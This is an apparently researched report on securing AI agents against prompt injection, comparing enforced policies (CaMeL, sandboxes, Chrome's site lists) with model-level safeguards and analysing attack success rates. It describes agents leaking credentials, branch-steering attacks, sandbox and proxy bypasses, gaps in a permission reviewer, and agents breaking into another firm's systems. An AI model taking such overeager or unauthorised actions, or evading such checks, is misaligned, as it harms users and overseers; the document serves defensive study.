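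The choice of planner mattered most. Three quite different models for operating the screen produced nearly the same results. In a smaller test of nine planners, the best completed 12 of 17 tasks. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, has its planner choose one step at a time without seeing untrusted results. It completed a similar share of tasks but multiplied token use by 29.6, compared with 1.88 for CaMeL.

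An attacker can no longer add steps to the plan but can still influence which steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, misleading content in an advertisement caused the second model to misreport the screen, and the agent followed a branch that was in the plan but led to the attacker's site. Their attacks also got past two checks they tried, which were comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion. CaMeL's labels offer little help, because a policy cannot separate dangerous clicks from safe ones without information about what each click does.

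CaMeL therefore gives its strongest guarantees to agents whose tools have well-defined functions, and weaker ones to agents that operate a computer the way a person does. For the firm, a bank connection that accepts only a named supplier and an amount would be much easier to protect than a logged-in browser.

### What explicit policies offer

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims three advantages for explicit policies over a model's judgement. One is interpretability, meaning that a stated rule explains each decision. When the software in *NOMOS* blocked the transfer, its message identified the rule and the condition the payment had failed to meet. A reviewing model can also write a reason for its verdict, but nothing guarantees that this reason produced the verdict.

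Software can also check an explicit policy against every case it describes, whereas a test of a model covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's plans this way before the agent calls any tool. It maps all the paths the planned program could take, and software called a model checker examines every path for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

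The rules can cover the order of events as well as single actions. For example, a company might require its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan lacks that approval step, CaMeLoT can reject it before the agent spends an hour investigating. But the map simplifies loops by letting them repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects safe plans.

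The remaining advantage is that a firm can tighten a policy without losing protection it already had. If the firm narrows the set of permitted actions, every action that was blocked before stays blocked. Retraining a model carries no such guarantee, because training against one kind of attack could weaken the model's resistance to another, so developers have to test it again.

This holds only if the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement keeps working correctly. A network address approved for Claude Cowork also accepted file uploads, which shows that a single entry can permit more than it appears to. If the service at an approved address adds a function, the agent gains an ability even though nobody has changed the list. A tighter policy still blocks everything the old one did, but it may also block something the agent needs.

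### What the position does not claim

The paper argues only for enforcing policies where the agent acts. It does not offer a way to stop models from deceiving or flattering people or making things up, and it sets aside broader questions of existential risk. CaMeL's reading model could still misstate what an invoice is for. If the bookkeeper only wanted a summary, the false summary would reach the screen without breaking any payment rule.

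The paper also acknowledges that a correctly enforced policy can still be wrong. If a fraudster's account is already on the approved list, the interpreter will allow every payment to it. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, welcomed CaMeL but was "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. Given the prompt from Anthropic's phishing exercise, its planner could therefore include the theft of the employee's credentials in the plan. Only a policy on the credentials, such as a rule against sending them to an outside address, would stop the theft.

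The position also leaves the reasoning and planning to the model. The paper does not claim that today's sandboxes and monitors are good enough. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which the paper attributes to gaps in how the developers had applied the principles.

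## The case for layers, with the environment first

Developers who sell agents today have to work with sandboxes that may have gaps and models that attackers may fool. Supporters of layered defences therefore combine controls in the agent's environment, which limit the damage it can do, with training and classifiers, which make damage less likely.

The payment limit comes first because firms tend to give a more reliable model more access. Suppose better training cuts the chance that the invoice agent makes a bad payment for the full amount of its limit in a given month from 1% to 0.1%, and the firm responds by raising that limit from £1,000 to £100,000. The expected loss rises from £10 to £100 a month, although the model is ten times more reliable. A payment limit also holds if the firm has misjudged the model's reliability.

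*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that controls outside the model should enforce every guarantee, whereas the layered view relies on the model to reduce the harm those controls still allow.

Anthropic published the most detailed public account of this approach in May 2026. The company is describing its own systems, and the account includes no outside assessment or count of incidents. It does describe four risks the company missed, which a purely promotional account would probably have left out.

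### Three ways to contain an agent

Claude.ai, the company's chat product, runs users' code in a temporary container on a server. Software called gVisor separates the programs in the container from the server's operating system. The container's files last only for the session, and none of the code runs on the user's computer. Before launch, the engineers therefore worked mainly on protecting the company's network and isolating customers from one another. The bookkeeper could upload an invoice and have the agent check the arithmetic, but the agent could not search the firm's files for the purchase order.

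Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed one, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users are developers who can read a shell command. It later added an OS-level sandbox that lets the agent write only inside its workspace and blocks network access by default.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. An agent with open network access could send out the user's access keys, and one that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. The limits also cover every program the agent's commands start. A proxy outside the sandbox handles network requests, checking each destination and asking the user about new ones.

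That announcement also promised that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", which was too strong. In its later account, Anthropic describes a privileged process outside the sandbox that determines whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injection or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom the company does not expect to judge shell commands. It uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel and files. Apart from a settings folder, the agent's code can access only the folders that the user shares, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting would have stopped Claude Code from deleting the only copy of a set of credentials during cleanup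 in Qu and colleagues' test.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside, a change it considers minor for security because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which of these tools to trust, as they would with any other software.

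| | Server container (claude.ai) | Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's code can reach | One session's files on a server | The local workspace, other files for reading, approved network addresses | Shared folders and approved network addresses |
| What it costs | Container start-up, no lasting workspace | Little delay | Starting a full virtual machine, less visibility for security staff |
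| What it asks of the user | Nothing | Judging shell commands | Choosing which folders and connectors to add |

Anthropic's own comparison lists no reliance on the user for Cowork. That is true of individual commands, but a user who shares the wrong folder or adds a powerful connector increases the potential damage before the agent does anything. The loss of visibility was one of the four missed risks. Security software that companies run on each computer to watch for suspicious activity cannot see inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

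None of the three patterns would make the bookkeeper's agent much safer, because its most dangerous access is a live banking session. A virtual machine could keep the agent away from the rest of the computer, but a fraudulent payment would still go through the bank's website like any other.

### Tested components and custom ones

Anthropic advises developers to build containment from long-tested components where they can. Virtual machine software, container software and filters on system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) have faced well-resourced attackers since long before agents existed. In all three products, these components held, while the company's own additions failed. Its custom network proxy, for instance, let data leave through an approved domain.

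Claude Code had a similar problem at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the harness read a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run commands before the user answered. The company fixed all three flaws by making the harness wait for the user's answer.

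The comparison is not entirely fair to custom code. A standard component does a general job, such as keeping one machine's memory apart from another's, while custom code has to apply rules specific to the product, like which account an agent may upload files to. Anthropic fixed the failed proxy with another custom proxy, placed inside the virtual machine because that was the only place where software could tell Cowork's own requests from an attacker's. Developers can't avoid writing such code, but they can keep it small and give it most of their review time, as Anthropic did before launching claude.ai.

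### Why human approval is a weak layer

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so an attentive person would approve most prompts too, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, Anthropic reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch, though it gives no direct measurement of attention.

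Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs that the agent has gone off course. Watching this way takes technical knowledge and steady attention, and it becomes harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because actions within the sandbox's limits no longer needed approval. Users are more likely to read the remaining prompts carefully, though the company does not report whether they became more selective. The figure also does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

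Approval works better when people can judge what they are being asked to approve. The bookkeeper could not tell whether a shell command is safe, but would probably notice a request to pay an account the firm had never used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still treat human approval as an important control for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

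The evidence from Claude Code doesn't contradict this advice, because it comes from people who faced a stream of small technical requests, which is a different task from answering one question before a large payment. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through approvals without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight", and it lists the effect of user fatigue among the questions that need study.

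### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the permission reviewer. Anthropic first uses ordinary rules to decide which actions need review. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so the harness allows them. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents. When a user turns on auto mode, the harness suspends any broad permission the user granted earlier, such as one allowing all shell commands, because the riskiest actions would otherwise bypass review.

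The reviewer, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations of its actions, so the agent cannot argue that the user implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's text is most likely to appear. If text on a web page leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer sees only a command to send passwords, which the user did not request.

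This leaves the reviewer with less context. If the agent cancels a computing job by name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. But Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When shown only the tool calls, the reviewer caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

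The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
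|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the reviewer then misses two to three times as many dangerous actions. A company with more at stake might prefer to use only the first stage and accept that it blocks roughly one harmless action in twelve. Anthropic chose to use both stages because auto mode is meant to avoid interruptions.

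A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure may be lower, because a reviewer that refuses one command will probably refuse a similar one.

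The 17% is uncertain because it amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the reviewer reads, so the reviewer may do worse on new cases. The 1,000 data thefts give a more precise estimate, but a program generated them, and they do not include an attacker who studies the reviewer's refusals and tries again.

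Even a much lower miss rate would not make the reviewer a security boundary, because an attacker who controls the agent can influence how it writes commands. The reviewer is another model-level safeguard, but a useful one because it does not directly receive the text that misled the agent.

Anthropic mostly agrees. In a footnote to its May account, it calls auto mode one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". But the main text describes auto mode as designed for situations where environmental defences are unavailable. For people who use it that way, the reviewer is the main protection left. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who had been reading every prompt carefully.

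### Google's design for Chrome

Google's browser agent works inside websites where the user has already logged in, so a sandbox around its code would not address the main danger. Parker's design extends the separation browsers already enforce between websites. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Information from sites on the first list can go only to sites on the second. Chrome hides everything else from the model, including an unrelated ad embedded in a permitted page.

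If the bookkeeper's agent had the supplier's portal on the first list and the bank on the second, an instruction to post the firm's balance on another website would fail. A payment to the wrong account would still go through, because the bank is on the second list. Google launched with a simpler version that tracked only the second list, to find out how often the limits would get in users' way.

Chrome relies on confirmations to catch harmful actions on permitted sites. Ordinary code checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. The user must also agree before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot read directly. Confirmation before a payment is less certain. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", and Google was still improving the accuracy of the checks behind that pause.

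Some parts of Chrome's outer layer are models, including the critic, which Parker calls a "high-trust system component". Google shields these models from web content, but they are still part of Chrome's trusted computing base, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would keep models out of that base. Google uses ordinary code for one check that it could have given to a model. A web address can carry private data to the site's owner, so Chrome lets the agent open a model-generated address only if that address is already known and public.

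In an August 2026 update, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the same main parts with more confidence. Chrome now requires human approval before any high-stakes action, and the critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an injection tries to redirect the agent. Berschadski does not say whether the mechanisms have changed since December, and neither account gives an attack success rate. David C advises organisations to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

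The update also covers controls for companies. Administrators can block transfers of sensitive data, and an agent can access only what its user can. The access limit would stop an agent from opening payroll files for an employee who isn't allowed to see them. It would not stop an attacker from misleading the bookkeeper's agent into making a payment, because the bookkeeper is allowed to make payments.

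### Industry and government guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limiting tools and actions in ways that nothing in the agent's context can override. It also cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker, and removing any one of them blocks that route.

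The bookkeeper's agent has all three, since it reads the firm's mailbox, receives email from strangers and can send replies. Restricting outgoing mail to approved recipients would make a leak much harder but would not prevent a misdirected payment, which requires no private data to leave the firm.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly argues that designers should concentrate on safeguards that do not depend on a language model, because models are "inherently confusable". No product can remove all the risk, and a system that cannot tolerate what remains may be a poor use for a language model. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion, similar to the one in *Conflux*, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from paying even genuine invoices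 that arrive by email.

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC advises organisations to work out first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice is to always run agents in a sandbox and to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting the agent's connection to the model as well as stopping its process.

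The NCSC's advice grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. An invoice agent could not work at the strictest level, because it has to reach the bank. It would need an intermediate level, with access only to approved addresses and perhaps a proxy that holds unusual requests for a person to approve. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox itself, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

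The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are the most cautious. They want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, widen an agent's access in stages, and prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs of their actions. The NCSC, in a summary that Greenberg quotes, says an agent that an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". But the joint guidance also recommends model-level safeguards, including an instruction hierarchy, injection filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy.

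In the United States, NIST has mostly produced groundwork. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, and that government could help by offering implementation guidance. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on how to identify and authorise agents. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

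NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitors and verifying containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

The companies and agencies both favour narrow permissions, enforced outside the model where possible, and human approval for the most consequential actions. Both also expect model-level safeguards to fail sometimes. They disagree more about which jobs an agent should do. The six agencies would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, whereas Berschadski promotes a browser agent that logs in to several billing platforms and reconciles the invoices.

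Each also leaves important decisions to the organisation that deploys the agent.

| Source | What the deployer has to decide |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Which folders, connectors and local tools to allow |
| Berschadski | Which data transfers to block and what each employee may access |
| Frontier Model Forum | How much usefulness to give up for security |
| NCSC, as reported by Turner | How much autonomy to grant, what the agent must never do, and how strictly to isolate it |
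| Australian Signals Directorate | Which tasks count as low-risk, which actions need approval, and who is accountable for errors |

Neither the Forum's brief nor the six-agency guidance sets an acceptable failure rate for a model-level safeguard. To decide whether a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is good enough for its accounts, a firm would have to work out for itself how much damage each miss could do.

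## How reliable a model can be against attackers who adapt

To judge whether a model-level safeguard protects its accounts well enough, a firm needs to know how often attackers get past it. The usual measure, the attack success rate, can mean either the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure is usually much higher, because one success is enough for the whole scenario to count.

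### What each side expects

People who favour relying on the model expect the attack success rate to keep falling as developers find better attacks and train on them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses before wide release, because earlier testing methods could not keep up with more capable models. In their view, an agent only needs to be harder to fool than the employee who would otherwise do the job.

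*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get through. This could be true even of a model that resists 999 attacks in 1,000, provided the attacker can make enough attempts. A falling success rate per attempt therefore supports the first view without refuting the second.

The two sides disagree about how the attack success rate changes as the attacker's budget grows. If the rate levels off well below 100%, the conjecture looks wrong. If it keeps climbing, better training has only made attacks more expensive, although that may be enough to protect a small firm that nobody would spend much to rob.

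### The latest measurements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it also tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security firm.

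Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, reports a test based on 28 scenarios from a red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models and replayed them. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic.

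Anthropic ran this comparison and sells the model that performed best. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other models may have had some, so this choice did not favour Claude.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also claims to be the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Carbon, which suggests that the model had withstood the others. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

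Replayed attacks don't adapt to the model being tested, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". It therefore also runs tests in which attackers refine their methods. For coding and computer use, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Each model reasoned in writing before acting.

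| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The added safeguards are probes in the first two settings and auto mode, which combines probes with the permission reviewer, in the browser.

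In each setting, roughly a tenth as many attempts succeeded against Opus 5 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Some of the improvement in coding may come from the test method, because the coding attacker had learned against earlier models before the testers used it on Opus 5.

Anthropic considers these conditions generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and they risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair point about a stranger who sends the bookkeeper one email after another, but a weaker one about someone who subscribes to the same product, practises on their own copy and sends only the version that works.

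More capable models are not always more robust. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. On the replayed attacks, the order was reversed, with success rates within 15 attempts of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, which was at 20.8%. These results fit better with the view that robustness depends on what each developer trained the model to resist than with the idea that intelligence alone will solve the problem.

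### Why attempts do not simply add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Attackers succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier 2026 model, in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reports a success rate of 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

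Rounding could explain that gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would also round to 0.1% and give 5.8%. But other tests show the same pattern, often much more strongly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeds 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 99%.

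| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, replayed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 alone, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5 alone, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
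| Opus 5 alone, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

The measured figures are lower because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. Suppose an agent is vulnerable in 5% of scenarios, where each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and immune in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 0.1%, the same as Opus 4.7's. With a hundred attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed in 87% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 4.3% of all scenarios, and more attempts could never raise the total above 5%.

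Adaptation, by contrast, raises the overall chance of success above what independent attempts would give, because an attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The measured 5 to 6% reflects both effects, so the attacker may still have learned from refusals even though the figure is below 9.5%.

Clustering also matters for a firm that wants to know how many attacks will succeed over a year. At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 attempts produce about 10 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But that average assumes the attacks resemble the mix in the benchmark, and a real attacker would choose the one most likely to succeed. In the example above, an attacker who found a weak scenario and used it against 10,000 copies of the agent could expect 200 successes.

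The contrast is even sharper in the computer-use test, where Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.54% amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked, so an attacker who knew which scenario it was would have succeeded much more often than the average suggests.

The 13 scenarios that survived all 200 attempts are the best evidence here against the conjecture that a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually. This evidence is limited, because some or all of them might still be breached with more attempts, even if it took ten thousand.

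### What a score of zero can show

With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this result would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43, being broken within ten attempts. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 scenarios would be 0.977¹²⁹, or about 5%.

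Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.23%, but attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so 129 is the safer count. Neither limit covers kinds of attack the red-teamers did not think of.

Much of the protection came from the safeguards. Opus 5 alone failed in 11 scenarios and Mythos 5 alone in 71, but with auto mode neither failed in any. This strongly supports the case for model-level protection, since its proponents include probes and reviewers in what they propose. A developer who calls the same model through an API without those safeguards should not expect the same result.

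Models with perfect or near-perfect scores on some tests have done worse on harder ones. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks in the AgentDojo tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but the replayed competition attacks succeeded against it about a fifth of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. OpenAI wrote in July that its latest models had also saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

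VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, without any safeguards, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. In the July test, which used a different set of coding scenarios, the later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40. The attackers had probably improved or the scenarios were harder; it is less likely that the newer model was worse.

An attack success rate also measures only the kind of failure the test checks for. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) relays Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time without the agent following any planted instruction.

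### What has changed since 2025

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier's view that no agentic AI system was secure against prompt injection. Two months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each defence using automated search and human testers. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

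Public competitions have tested agents at a scale that a single research team lacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

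These results are for older models, and the best current ones are much harder to attack. The clearest comparison is in computer use. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attackers had broken Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. The July test had 14 scenarios, and Opus 5 failed in one. If the two tests used the same scenarios, this is a large improvement in five months.

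Anthropic replaced its browser test with a harder one, so the higher attack success rate published for a later model doesn't show that Claude became easier to attack. In November 2025, an attacker that combined known techniques succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser extension with no added safeguards. In the harder test, in July 2026, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 31.5%.

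The lesson from *The Attacker Moves Second* still applies, because a defence's first score reflects only the attacks its developers tried. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 figures, it was still setting up a bug bounty to reward outsiders for attacking the model directly and finding weaknesses the company had missed.

### When the instruction comes from the user

All of these tests put the hostile text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool result. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the text arrived as the user's own request, and the agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Even with so few runs, the true rate for that prompt was probably at least 80%.

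A model with a perfect score on every injection test could also have carried out the theft. Injection resistance means not letting outside text override the user's instructions. Here the user's request included the theft, and a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would have prioritized that request over anything it read later.

After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt would have been an ordinary indirect injection to one of those agents, and the model's resistance to injection would have helped. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

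A model could still refuse on other grounds, because sending credentials to an unknown address is suspicious whoever requests it. But this is a judgement about harm, which requires different training and produces its own false alarms, since developers routinely move credentials between systems for legitimate reasons.

A new model can improve against one kind of prompt injection while getting worse against another. Opus 5.5 matches or beats Opus 5 at resisting injections that arrive through tools. But according to its system card, as quoted by Digital Matters, it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt. Anthropic calls this a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

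The bookkeeper would therefore take a risk that the headline injection scores don't measure when pasting a supplier's email into the chat and asking for a summary. Fixing that regression would not have stopped the phishing attack either, because the employee wanted the agent to carry out the pasted prompt, whereas the bookkeeper only wants it to summarise the email.

### Which failure rate would justify which access

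To compare a failure rate with a level of access, a firm needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make and how much one success would cost. Let q(k) be the chance that an attacker with a budget of k attempts succeeds at least once, L the most the agent could lose, and T the expected loss the firm will accept from one determined attacker. If L is the loss from the whole attack, the access is acceptable when

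q(k) × L ≤ T, or q(k) ≤ T / L.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm sets T at £500. The last column shows how many independent scenarios an agent would have to pass, with no failures, to support each rate with 95% confidence.

| What the agent can lose | Highest acceptable q(k) | Clean scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000, through a capped payment tool | 50% | 5 |
| £10,000, through a higher cap | 5% | 59 |
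| £500,000, through the whole account | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The browser result would support the first two levels of access if the 129 scenarios resembled the firm's work and ten attempts were a realistic number for an attacker to make. The test is far too small to support the third level, which gives the agent the whole account. That would require a test more than 20 times as large, and one new failure might put the rate back above the limit.

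The number of attempts to allow an attacker is the hardest figure to choose. Someone who sends the same email to thousands of firms may make one attempt at each, while a criminal who knows that an agent controls £500,000 could spend weeks practising on a private copy. Fifteen or even 200 attempts would poorly represent that criminal. The firm can limit attempts on its live system by monitoring for them, but it can't limit practice elsewhere.

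A more useful test would let outsiders attack the complete product, with its safeguards on, and publish the success rate at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. A success rate that stayed flat across that range would be strong evidence against the conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, and would justify giving the agent more access than any single percentage could. If the rate kept rising, the firm could still use the agent, but it would have to base the payment limit on how much a patient attacker could steal.

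## Whether outside rules can express what the user wants

A firm can cap an agent's payments without knowing anything about a particular invoice, but most of what a bookkeeper wants from the agent is harder to put into a rule. If the bookkeeper types "pay the usual invoices", controls outside the model can't interpret "usual", because they work with network addresses, files and tool calls. Someone has to translate the request into those terms, and the software will enforce the translation even if it is wrong.

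### From a request to a rule

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, strict enforcement normally needs both a policy language with an exact meaning and a fixed set of actions for the policy to cover. An operating system has both, because a program can act only through a known list of system calls. An agent, by contrast, can open any web address and combine its tools in new ways during a task. Its instructions also contain words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on the situation.

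The firm could try several rules for the usual invoices.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent may use the bank's website | Too loose: it allows any payment to anyone |
| The agent may repeat last month's payments exactly | Too tight: the printing bill changes with every order, so the agent can pay little except the rent |
| The agent may pay each approved supplier once this month, up to £600 | Right for this month, but next month the printer sends two bills and the yearly insurance costs £1,800 |

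To write the third rule, somebody had to know what this month's invoices looked like, and reading them was the agent's job.

Even a sensible limit can have a loophole. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent check out a shopping cart worth less than $50. An agent could spend $98 by checking out two $49 carts, so the rule also has to count purchases.

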